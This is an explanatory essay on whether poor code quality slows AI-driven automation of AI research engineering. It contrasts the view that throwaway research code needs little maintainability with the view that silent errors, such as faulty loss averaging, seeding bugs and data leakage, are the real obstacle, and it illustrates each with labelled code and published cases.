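# Does poor code quality slow the automation of AI research engineering?

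## What AI research engineering is, and what code quality covers

AI research engineering is the part of AI research that consists of building, running and debugging experiments and the software they need. AI agents, meaning language models that can edit files and run programs on their own, now do a large share of it. Thomas Kwa (July 2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, remarked that people write very little code by hand any more. Agents' code often passes its automated tests but falls short of what a software project's maintainers would accept. Whether that shortfall slows AI research much is disputed.

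A researcher might ask an agent for a script that trains a small language model on a new mix of data. The script runs to the end and passes its tests, but a colleague dislikes the code because one function is 400 lines long and the same file path appears in six places. If the researcher gets an answer from the script and deletes it the next week, it is hard to name any harm from these flaws, because they would have made the code hard for the colleague to extend and nobody was going to extend it.

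Now suppose the script loads the old mix of data by mistake. It still runs and passes its tests, and the researcher concludes that the new mix makes no difference. Deleting the script afterwards does not correct that false conclusion.

On the short-lived-code view, gaps in maintainability (how easily someone else, human or AI, can understand, change and extend code) barely slow AI research, because researchers soon discard most of the code they write for experiments. On the silent-error view, the main obstacle in research code is silent errors. These are mistakes, such as using the wrong data, that let code run and pass its tests but make its result wrong or misleading. The two views don't directly contradict each other, since someone could agree that ugly code is harmless in a throwaway script and still expect wrong results to take up much of the time that agents save.

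### One experiment from idea to conclusion

Suppose a researcher suspects that near-duplicate documents in the training data make a language model worse at arithmetic. Testing this takes several stages, most of which involve writing code.

The idea needs no code. For the data, the researcher writes a script that finds near-duplicates and produces two datasets, one with them and one without. The training code usually exists already, so the researcher changes the part that reads data and adds some settings. Running the experiment takes short scripts that submit jobs to a computing cluster, and someone has to watch the logs. Evaluation code then runs both models on arithmetic questions, extracts the answer from each reply and compares it with the key. For the analysis, the researcher writes a few dozen lines to average over repeated runs and draw a graph, then judges, from the results all this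 code produced, whether the difference is real.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found much the same sequence in interviews for the research group Epoch AI with eight AI researchers and engineers. They described the work as a loop. A researcher who sees an odd-looking graph goes back to form a hypothesis about a bug, then tests it with a small experiment. Planning mattered a great deal to them but took little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging took a lot. One participant expected to need five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method, and estimated that debugging makes up about 70% of coding time if it includes everything after the first failure. The running stage varied most. Participants with small experiments barely mentioned it, whereas one who worked at large scale painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs.

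The code in this example is of two kinds. The script that removes duplicates and the analysis notebook are experiment code, which one person or a small team writes to answer one research question. The training loop and the evaluation program are shared infrastructure, which many people reuse across experiments. Owen draws a similar distinction between prototype engineering, which produces the first working version of an experiment, and performance engineering, which makes an established system faster or lighter on memory. The two distinctions don't match exactly, since a prototype can be a small change inside the shared training loop. The kind of code an agent is working on matters for the dispute because problems in shared infrastructure affect more people. An awkward duplicate-removal script troubles its author for a week, but an awkward training loop slows down everyone who has to change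 it, and a mistake in the shared evaluation program can affect every result it produces.

When Owen asked what AI would take over in the following five years, all eight participants named implementation work, such as coding and debugging, rather than forming hypotheses or analyzing results. They disagreed about how far this automation would go. Two expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments on their own, two expected only a modest effect on research, and the other four fell in between. The sample is tiny and the forecasts are now of historical interest, but one participant's objection is still relevant. When shown a sample debugging task with an explicit error, this researcher said that help would be most valuable for bugs that produce wrong results without throwing an error.

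### Three properties that "code quality" runs together

People who call code good may mean that it passes its tests, that it is easy to maintain, or that it computes what the researcher intended. Even a few lines of code can have some of these properties and lack others.

Say the researcher wants a model's accuracy on a set of questions, meaning the share of *all* the questions that it answered correctly, so that a blank answer counts as wrong. The one test feeds in three answers, two of them right and none blank, and expects exactly 0.67. Here are three attempts in the programming language Python:

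```python
# Meets the test. Hard to read, and not what the researcher meant.
def f(p, k):
    z = [a == b for a, b in zip(p, k) if a]
    return round(sum(z) / len(z), 2)

# Easy to read. Fails the test, and not what the researcher meant.
def accuracy(answers, key):
    """Share of all questions that the model answered correctly."""
    correct = sum(answer != truth for answer, truth in zip(answers, key))
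    return round(correct / len(key), 2)

# What the researcher meant. Fails the test, and hard to read.
def g(p, k):
    return sum(map(str.__eq__, p, k)) / len(k)
```

The function `accuracy` has clear names and a description, but it uses `!=` where it needs `==`, so it counts wrong answers instead of right ones. It returns 0.33 and fails the test. The function `g` handles blanks properly and fails only because it returns 0.6667 where the test requires 0.67, a rounding difference that doesn't matter to the researcher.

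The function `f` is troublesome because the condition `if a` drops every blank answer before the division. The test passes because it contains no blank answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, `f` returns 0.75, but the researcher wanted the accuracy over all 100 questions, which is 0.45. The function raises no error, and 0.75 is a believable accuracy.

Renaming `f`, adding a description and spelling out the variables would satisfy a reviewer who cares about style, but the function would still return 0.75. Still, a reader is more likely to notice the missing blanks in a clear function than in a cryptic one, and over three thousand lines the difference could be large. So maintainability may matter even on the silent-error view, because it helps people find mistakes, including in code that nobody will ever extend.

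### Tests, pull requests and the time horizon

The check that expects 0.67 is a unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows and checks that the code produces it. Software projects accumulate hundreds or thousands of unit tests, which developers run after every change. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's main codebase. The project's maintainers read it, ask for revisions, and accept or refuse it. Code is mergeable if they would accept it without substantial further work, so whether it is mergeable also depends on readability, fit with the rest of the project, and much else that unit tests don't cover.

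Test-based grading scores code only by whether it passes a fixed set of automated tests. The benchmark SWE-bench works this way, with tasks drawn from real problem reports and pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. This method saves people from reading thousands of submissions, but it gives full marks to a submission like `f`. METR has found that code that passes the tests is often not mergeable.

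The best-known summary of what agents can do also relies on automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

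In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples of how long different tasks take people. Picking out the file that probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

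A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The human is someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and would be slower than a regular member of the team. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

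Forecasters of automated AI research rely on this number because few other measures cover so many years in a single unit. Models soon reach the top score on an ordinary benchmark, which then can't be used to compare them. Rein said the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months from 2024 on. Anyone who trusts the trend can extend it to tasks as long as a real research project. Rein's rule of thumb was that at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, it becomes plausible to delegate weeks of work to AI and speed up AI progress quite a bit. The tasks also suit these forecasts, because METR concentrates on software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It does so partly because AI that speeds up AI research is the danger that concerns it most, and partly because a program can check the answers.

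Code quality matters to the forecasts because of that second reason. Rein granted that automatic scoring might lead METR to overestimate what models can do, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work holistically. A forecast based on passing solutions will predict automation too early if half of those solutions would be useless to a working researcher, but not if researchers can use nearly all of them.

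The scale also has weaknesses that have little to do with quality. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimates at the top of the scale are also very noisy. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours.

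In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Some critics think the forecasts are already far off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company differs from a benchmark in many ways, so we can't tell from these ratios how much of the gap comes from poor code.

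### From faster coding to faster research

Forecasts of this kind end in a claim about speed, which can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI increases the code produced per hour of coding. Researcher uplift, which some writers call serial labor acceleration, is how many times faster staff without AI would have to work, at everything they do, to match their output with AI. Research speedup is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research as a whole, taking into account both labor and computing power.

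A project might take a researcher ten days of work, five of them coding, plus ten days of waiting for a training run. If an agent makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the researcher's work takes five and a half days, so a coding uplift of ten becomes a researcher uplift of about 1.8. The training run still takes ten days, so the whole project shrinks from 20 days to 15.5 and moves about 1.3 times as fast.

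This arithmetic is crude, because people change what they do when code takes less effort to write, and a researcher can start another project during the wait. But the quantities still differ. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, who tried to work out what that implies for researchers, noted first that it does not mean eight times as much research. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly separates research labor from total research effort, because extra labor may achieve little without enough computing power to run the experiments it produces.

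Silent errors add another complication. The script that loaded the wrong data counts fully toward coding uplift, because the agent wrote it in minutes and it ran. But it set the research back by wasting computing time, along with any later work that people base on its false conclusion.

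## The case that short-lived research code needs little maintainability

Researchers argued for tolerating ugly experiment code before capable coding agents existed, when they wrote the code themselves. Oliver Daniels, a PhD student at UMass Amherst, gives a fairly complete version of the argument in *Write Good Enough Code, Quickly*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He started his doctorate writing code the way programming courses teach, with comments, unit tests and no repetition. Six months later he had decided that much of this effort was misplaced in machine-learning research.

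Daniels's main reason is that research code is used only for a short time. Careful structure helps a company that will use a program for years, but Daniels says the typical research project lasts weeks to months. If a researcher spends an hour making a function general, the function has to save at least an hour before the project ends to be worth the effort.

Few people work on the code in that time. Daniels describes a small number of closely involved collaborators, often one or none, compared with the large, fragmented teams at a company. Much of what reviewers ask for, such as descriptions of every function, is information that strangers would need but the author already has. A physics PhD student who replied to the post said legibility matters less because nobody will need the code later, including the person who wrote it.

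Daniels also thinks of research as a series of bets, where the aim is to learn the outcome of each as fast as possible. If ten ideas take a day of coding each, a researcher can try them all in ten days. Polishing the code for half a day per idea raises the total to fifteen days, and most of that polishing goes into ideas that fail.

James Betker, an engineer who moved from Google to OpenAI (*I've Joined OpenAI*, 2022), argues that research code is hard to polish well even with time to spare. In most software, he writes in *Research Code* (2024), people know their goal early on, so they can write design documents and unit tests. Researchers don't know how they will reach their goal, and it has usually changed by the end. They take notes on what failed and try one-off implementations directly. When something works, they often freeze that code and branch off from it for the next attempt. On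 this account, a tidy general framework written in the first week is mostly a guess about what the researcher will want to vary in the sixth week.

The remaining issue is technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts cause later. Daniels grants that messy code may create it, but "you don't have to pay if you scrap the entire project". The argument rests mostly on this premise, which depends on the others. If projects are short and most bets fail, researchers never have to do most of the extra work, though they still have to do it on projects that succeed.

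### What agents add to the argument

If an agent can rewrite a script in minutes, nobody has to maintain it. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) uses the term "regeneration" for having agents produce a new implementation from requirements, tests and other records instead of starting from the old code. Colin Raffel reports in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* that a Gemini model took fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar to do experiment work that would have taken him or a student a day or two. Cheap code also encourages people to build software for a single use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on asking for "bespoke single-use apps", such as an experiment tracker made for one project.

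Treude is much less sure that regeneration works for software people depend on. In one example he cites, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times, and every version passed all 37 evaluations. But it worked from 805 lines of records, more than three times the length of the module. Regeneration can also lose knowledge that exists only in the old code. Treude imagines agents leaving out a safeguard that someone added after a failure but never documented or tested. The research equivalent might be a line that skips a corrupted data file. Such omissions matter somewhat less in experiment code because the researcher usually wants the next experiment rather than a faithful copy of the last one, but that line would still matter if both experiments use the same data.

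Rewriting code also doesn't assure the researcher that the new code is right. Willison himself says that new code has become almost free, but that good code, which he defines partly as code that people *know* works, still costs significantly more.

Agents might also cope better with messy code than people do. METR's *Research Update* (2025) raises the possibility that documentation, formatting and tests matter less to AI systems because they have more memorized knowledge than people, better short-term memory, faster typing and cheaper labor. METR judges this "somewhat unlikely" because these practices seem useful to anyone as a project grows.

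There is some evidence on both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) relays colleagues' reports that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Fewer researchers now bring such problems to the teams that used to help them, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. On the other side, Treude cites an informal experiment in which an agent needed 83% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads) to make the same change to a 17,000-line agent-written file after someone reorganized it. So structure does matter to agents, but its effect on research speed is less clear, because reading extra text uses an agent's time and the company's money but may take very little of the researcher's attention. Documentation could matter more to an agent than to a person if the agent keeps no memory between sessions and has to relearn the codebase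 each time.

### Strict projects and looser labs

Much of the evidence that agents' code falls short comes from mature open-source software. METR's update used two large projects with hundreds of contributors and very high standards, and METR notes that many projects have lower standards. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. A forum commenter was wary of applying that result to AI labs, partly because a former OpenAI employee's account suggested that the company had large repositories that people didn't fully understand and no uniform code guidelines.

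Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes one giant, mostly Python codebase in which libraries by Google veterans sit alongside throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their PhDs. Nobody enforced style guides across the company. In such a codebase, many of the flaws that lead open-source maintainers to reject an agent's code might not bother anyone.

Some of the objections are certainly small. A participant in METR's trial recalled, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, losing part of the time AI saved to repeated fixes of simple breaches of convention, such as `||` where the project wanted `??`. Both are JavaScript operators that supply a fallback value, and the participant thought that stored instructions would prevent a lot of this work. (Even this convention isn't purely cosmetic. If a setting is 0, `||` replaces it with the fallback and `??`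 keeps it, so the wrong choice can cause a silent error.)

French-Owen also describes problems that may have come from this looseness. He saw about half a dozen libraries for things like managing queues, and the automated checks on the main codebase broke more often than one might expect. Running the tests could take about half an hour. He concluded that a codebase needs more guardrails as more developers contribute to it. He spent his last months there launching a product, so his account is better evidence about the company's shared code than about its experiments.

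### When cleaning pays

The argument amounts to a simple rule. Let p be the chance that someone keeps the code, n the number of later changes if they do, and d the extra time that messiness adds to each change. Cleaning the code now pays only if

cost of cleaning < p × n × d

METR estimated, very roughly, that agents' submissions that already passed their tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work before they could be merged. Suppose cleaning up a script also takes 26 minutes. A researcher gives the script a one-in-ten chance of survival, expects to change it five times if it survives, and guesses that the mess would add ten minutes to each change. Cleanup would then save an expected 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5 minutes, much less than it takes. For a shared library that the team will certainly keep and change 50 times, the same cleanup would save 1 × 50 × 10 = 500 minutes, about nineteen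 times as long as it takes.

These inputs are illustrative, and even the 26 minutes comes from a different kind of code, but varying them shows when the answer would change. If cleaning the script saves ten minutes on each of five later changes, it saves time overall only if the script's chance of survival is above 52%. At a one-in-ten chance, the script would need more than 26 such changes. Whether real experiment code comes near those values depends on how long it lasts, which people can measure.

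The case for leaving the script alone is even stronger because the researcher can clean it later, once it is clear that the script will stay in use. Waiting cuts the expected cleaning time from 26 minutes to 2.6, or somewhat more if the researcher has forgotten the details by then. One researcher's rule of thumb, from another forum discussion, is to start nearly all code as a hacky notebook and reorganize it when it becomes unpleasant to work in.

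The rule also limits how much harm messy code can do to a sensible team, which can live with the mess or clean it up, whichever takes less time. So a team willing to clean up the library in the example loses 26 minutes to it rather than 500.

Agents change every term in the rule. Easier rewriting lowers p, and if agents read messy code easily, d falls too. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-generated files receive significantly less maintenance than human-written ones, which hints that n may be low as well, though people may just use those files less. But agents can make more changes in a day than a person would, which raises n. And if an agent does the cleaning and takes up only two minutes of the researcher's attention, even the throwaway script is worth cleaning, since two minutes is less than five. That would be a reason to write tidier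 code, but it would also mean that poor maintainability slows research even less, because fixing it would take so little of the researcher's time.

### Where the argument stops

Daniels says his advice applies most strongly to early-stage research and most weakly to large shared tools such as PyTorch, the library in which many researchers build neural networks. The physics student who agreed with him writes a new main file for each research question, with the numbers typed straight into it, but builds on code that an earlier researcher had cleaned up for publication. The student is "extremely happy" that this predecessor did not follow Daniels's advice. Because the cleanup took the predecessor's time but helped someone else, a researcher who counts only their own time will clean up too little.

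It can also be hard to tell whether a script will be short-lived. French-Owen reports that most ideas at OpenAI began as small experiments and that promising ones went into a bigger training run. Scripts that worked are therefore more likely to survive, and their authors couldn't have picked them out beforehand. Agents may be making reuse more common. Willison quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, whose agent searches colleagues' discussions, fetches their experimental code and takes the useful changes for his own experiment. It is riskier to assume that nobody else will need a script when a colleague's agent can find it and copy from it.

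Daniels explicitly rejects error-prone spaghetti code, because a researcher who wants results quickly needs code that works. He assumes his readers already know standard software practice, and says that those who aren't perfectionists should probably do the opposite of what he advises. He also argues that keeping everything in one long notebook helps with correctness, because researchers constantly reread their code and notice errors.

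This last point doesn't carry over easily to agents, because it relies on an author who has the whole program in mind. So does the claim that a small team needs little documentation. If an agent wrote the script and the researcher only looked at the final graph, nobody reread the code, and the one person on the project knows it no better than an outside reviewer would. The p × n × d rule counts the time that messy code adds to later changes, but not the harm from a mistake that a clearer script would have exposed.

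### What the view predicts about research speed

If the short-lived-code view is right, poor maintainability should reduce researcher uplift very little. In the earlier example of a project with ten days of work, the uplift was about 1.82. Suppose the project needs ten scripts and messy code adds the expected five minutes of work per script. The researcher then works 50 minutes longer, and with eight-hour days the uplift falls to about 1.78. Spending 26 minutes cleaning up every script would instead lower it to about 1.66. With the ten-day training run included, the project grows from 15.5 days to 15.6 with messy code, or to about 16 with cleanup.

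A forecaster who holds this view would discount test-based results only slightly when predicting how fast agents speed up experiments. They would discount them more for shared infrastructure, but only to account for the time needed to clean the code, rather than the much greater time lost by leaving it messy.

OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but expects that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. On the short-lived-code view, this gap should come mainly from limited computing power and work that agents can't yet do, and very little from repairing untidy code. The view would be hard to defend if researchers at AI labs spent a large part of each week untangling agent-written code, or if agents saved them less time as their codebases aged.

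## The case that silent errors are the hard part of research code

When a shop's website charges customers twice, they complain and the company fixes the bug. A research script has no customers, so if it produces a wrong but believable number or graph, nobody has a reason to complain. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) use this difference to explain why companies are decades ahead of scientists in testing software. Companies lose business if they leave bugs in their products, but few people gain anything by correcting a flawed scientific result, so errors often persist for years.

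### How machine-learning code goes wrong without failing

Karpathy, who now asks agents for single-use apps, described the problem as early as 2019 in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. In most programs, he wrote, a mistake tends to raise an error, for instance when a function receives text instead of a number. A mistake in training code usually raises no error, and the network still trains but ends up a bit worse than it should be. He concluded that a "fast and furious" approach to training "only leads to suffering", which is hard to reconcile with Daniels's advice to settle each research bet as fast as possible.

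Silent errors are hard to catch partly because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Unit tests need a known answer, but researchers run an experiment because they don't know how accurate the new model will be. Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, discuss this as the "oracle problem", an oracle being whatever supplies the expected output. Disappointing accuracy may come from a bug, but it may also come from wrong labels in the data or a learning method that doesn't suit the task. The researcher who removes near-duplicate documents and sees no change in the model's arithmetic score can't tell from the score whether duplicates are harmless or the script loaded the same data both times.

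Researchers have some sense of what a sound result looks like, but Sengupta observes in *The Impending Rise of Vibe Science* that turning this knowledge into concrete tests is hard and that scientists don't often do it.

Training can also partly make up for a mistake. Programs that train image classifiers often add mirrored copies of the pictures for variety. If the label depends on direction, as with an arrow pointing left, the program has to flip the label as well. In Karpathy's example, the programmer forgets to do this, but the network can still do surprisingly well because it can learn to recognize mirrored pictures and reverse its answer for them. He has also seen code that accidentally mixes information between unrelated training examples, and the network typically learns to ignore the stray information. In both cases the remaining symptom is a small loss of performance.

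Random variation between runs can easily hide a drop of that size. Two runs of the same training code give different scores if they start from different random weights or process the data in a different order. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a bug lowers the score by half a point. The researcher would need 32 runs with the bug and 32 without it for the gap to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. They would also need a correct version of the code to compare with, which someone who doesn't suspect a bug doesn't have.

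### Six kinds of silent error

Silent errors can enter at any stage, from loading the data to comparing the final scores. These are six common kinds:

| Error | How the result goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Leakage of test data into training | The model has seen test questions, or clues to their answers, so its score is too high. |
| Wrong loss or metric | The program optimizes or reports a slightly different quantity from the intended one, as `f` did when it dropped blank answers. |
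| Faulty answer extraction | The evaluation code misreads a reply, for example by marking "twelve" wrong because the key has "12". |
| Repeated random seeds | Random choices that should differ come out the same, so the data are less varied than planned. |
| Weak baselines | The researcher tunes the new method carefully and the old one barely, so the new one looks better than it is. |
| Code that differs from the stated method | The program carries out another procedure, and the researcher credits the result to a method that never ran. |

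Karpathy mentions an example of the last kind. Training code often caps the size of the gradient, which determines how the network's weights change at each step, so that a few odd examples can't throw the network off. Some people instead cap the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Once an example's loss is above the cap, small changes to the weights no longer change the capped value, so the network learns nothing from that example, even though the researcher believes it is learning cautiously from it.

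A weak baseline is different because every line of the program may be correct. Someone could review all the code and still miss the problem, which is that less effort went into the baseline than into the method it is compared with.

### An average that passes its test

A wrong loss can come from arithmetic that looks sensible. A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. The training code computes a loss for each token and averages over all the tokens in a batch. If the batch is too big for the available memory, the code can split it into micro-batches, process them one after another and combine the results before updating the model. *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular AI library, gives the example of using four micro-batches of eight texts in place of a batch of 32. The update should be the same as if all 32 had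 fitted in memory.

Say one micro-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The correct average over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 4.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.2

A programmer might instead average the two averages:

(4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0

This gives the 10 tokens the same total weight as the 90, so each token in the small micro-batch counts nine times as much as each token in the large one. The training code uses this loss to update the model, so the mistake affects training as well as the reported number.

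If w is the first micro-batch's share of the tokens, and a and b are the two average losses, the error is (½ − w)(a − b). In the example, that is 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8. When both micro-batches have the same number of tokens, w is ½ and the error is zero whatever the losses are. So a test with equal lengths passes:

```python
def mean_loss(totals, tokens):
    return sum(t / n for t, n in zip(totals, tokens)) / len(totals)

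assert mean_loss([200, 100], [50, 50]) == 3.0   # passes: 300 / 100 is 3.0
print(mean_loss([40, 180], [10, 90]))           # prints 3.0, should be 2.2
```

Widely used training libraries contained this error until October 2024. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the makers of one such library, credits the researcher Zhaofeng with discovering it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it three years later. Unsloth trained a model with batches of 16 texts, split up in various ways. The loss should have been the same each time, but more splitting always gave a higher loss. When Unsloth left out the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves lined up, which showed that the division caused the gap. Many people had blamed the rounding that computers do in every sum, but more precise arithmetic produced the same gap.

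Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledged that the company's Transformers library had had the issue "for some time". The company shipped a fix in less than 24 hours, about three years after Zhaofeng's discovery. In an earlier forum thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the averaging was plain wrong, and a reply defended it as the natural extension of averaging within a batch. The reply would be correct if every micro-batch had the same number of tokens.

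Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens had a loss of 2.0 and the 90 had 4.0, the faulty average would still be 3.0, below the correct 3.8. So a researcher can't count on recognizing the error by its direction. A larger error is much easier to spot. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of a later version of the library saw a loss that was far too high with accumulation switched on, and went straight to the code to find out why.

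We don't know how much harm the averaging error did. Unsloth compared the weights of models trained with and without splitting, and found that the distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. These figures don't show whether the models got worse at anything. A researcher who compared two learning rates on the same data probably reached the right conclusion, because the error affected both runs in much the same way. The error would have mattered more to someone comparing a dataset of texts of similar length with one of very mixed lengths.

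### The same random numbers in every worker

Another common mistake involved two standard tools, PyTorch and the numerical library NumPy. PyTorch can prepare training data in several worker processes at once. On many systems, each worker starts as a copy of the main process, including the state of NumPy's random number generator, so all the workers drew the same "random" numbers. When four workers cropped images at random, the crop positions came in identical sets of four.

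The model still trained, but on less varied data than the researcher planned. A quick check with a single worker would not have revealed the mistake, because there was no second worker to repeat its numbers. PyTorch's tutorial on custom datasets contained the same mistake.

An obvious fix, giving each worker its own number as a seed, makes the workers differ from one another but leaves a second problem. By default, PyTorch starts new workers for each pass through the data, and they begin with the same seeds again, so the model gets the same crops on every pass. PyTorch's documentation shows a better method, which derives NumPy's seed from a PyTorch seed that changes between passes. PyTorch's developers later made the library seed NumPy automatically.

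### Errors in published work

Kapoor and Narayanan have collected the largest set of cases, all involving leakage. For *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they found 22 reviews of errors in 17 fields that had taken up machine learning. Together, these reviews identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They treat the 2023 count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

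Some of the leaks are easy to understand once someone points them out. One model predicted whether patients had high blood pressure using inputs that included whether they took drugs for it. In another study, the researchers wanted to know how well a model would work on new patients, but tissue images from the same patients appeared in both the training and test data.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on civil war in more detail. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex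 models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught these mistakes by reading the papers, and Narayanan writes that he has made such errors several times in his own work.

Their count covers studies that use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or war. It leaves out research on machine-learning methods, which is closer to what AI labs do, so we can't use it to estimate how often a lab's experiments go wrong.

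There is less evidence from AI research itself. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025) describes a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five papers on language technology. Every one had bugs, reporting errors or similar problems. In one case, two systems had exactly the same score. The team thought this looked odd and traced it to a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation. If the bug had shifted the two scores by different amounts, it might well have gone unnoticed.

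*What we know about machine learning's replication crisis* gives an example of weak baselines. A team tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods could beat six of those. Rege, in *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, estimates that he finds something wrong in about a third of the papers he reads closely enough to extend, though some of the problems don't affect the main claim. The first is a small sample and the second is one person's impression, but they make it hard to believe that silent errors are rare when people write the code.

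### Many bugs do no harm

A defender of quick experiment code could still argue that most bugs don't matter. Leotta and colleagues tested this on a popular library's code for two learning algorithms, a small neural network and logistic regression. They used a tool to create faulty versions of the code, each with a single fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. They ran 576 faulty versions of the neural network and 732 of logistic regression, each on nine datasets.

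| What happened | Neural network | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The faulty line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| It ran, and accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed or didn't finish | 27% | 18% |
| The program finished with a different accuracy | 9% | 5% |

So between two thirds and three quarters of the faults changed nothing. (Leotta and colleagues call these faults "silent", which isn't what the word means here.) The objection is partly right, because a researcher who hunted down every bug would spend much of their time on bugs that have no effect.

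But most of the harmless faults were in lines that never ran. Among runs in which the faulty line ran and the program finished normally, accuracy changed in 26% for the neural network and 17% for logistic regression. Researchers also keep changing settings and data, so a faulty line that didn't run in one experiment may run in the next.

Individual risks of this size add up. Reiter's rule of thumb is at least one bug per 100 lines, even in well-tested commercial software. If a 500-line script has five silent faults, each with an independent 17% chance of changing the result, the chance that at least one changes it is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

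The changed results often looked believable. In 215 of the neural network's 464 altered runs, accuracy fell but stayed at or above two thirds of its original value, and in another 64 it rose. A bug that raises accuracy is especially awkward in research, because a researcher who has just tried a new idea will be inclined to credit the idea.

The harm could also depend on the dataset. Thirteen faults, about 1% of the total, cut accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on one dataset and by no more than 5 on each of the other eight. The library's official unit tests missed two of the thirteen. One of those two came from changing `-=` to `+=` in a single line. It lowered accuracy by 38 points on a dataset for classifying people by body mass index. It had no effect on three other datasets and slightly improved the result on a fourth, so someone who tried the code only on those four would have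 seen no reason to distrust it.

The main reply to the objection is that most faults may be harmless, but researchers can't tell in advance which ones are, so they still have to check. The experiment supports that reply for small, classical algorithms and random one-line faults. We can't infer from it the rate in language-model research, where the worst mistakes may be misunderstandings of the task rather than wrong symbols. The experiment also measured changes in accuracy rather than in conclusions, and a bug that lowers two methods' scores by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

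### What the view predicts about research speed

People made all the mistakes described above without using agents. Errors that are equally common with and without AI don't reduce the speedup from AI. If one experiment in ten has to start over whether a person or an agent writes the code, research with and without AI loses the same share of its time, and the speedup stays the same. Silent errors would reduce the speedup only if agents made them more often than people do, or if finding them took human time that agents don't save.

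The second condition could hold even if agents were as careful as people, because a researcher who writes code by hand checks much of it along the way. In the earlier example, an agent cut a project's ten days of work to 5.5, for a researcher uplift of 1.82. Suppose the researcher then needs two days to become as sure of the agent's code as they would have been of their own. The work now takes 7.5 days and the uplift falls to 1.33, whereas leaving the scripts messy only lowered it to 1.78. If the researcher skips the check and a silent error makes the ten-day training run worthless, repeating the run stretches the project from 15.5 days to at least 25.5, compared with 20 days without AI.

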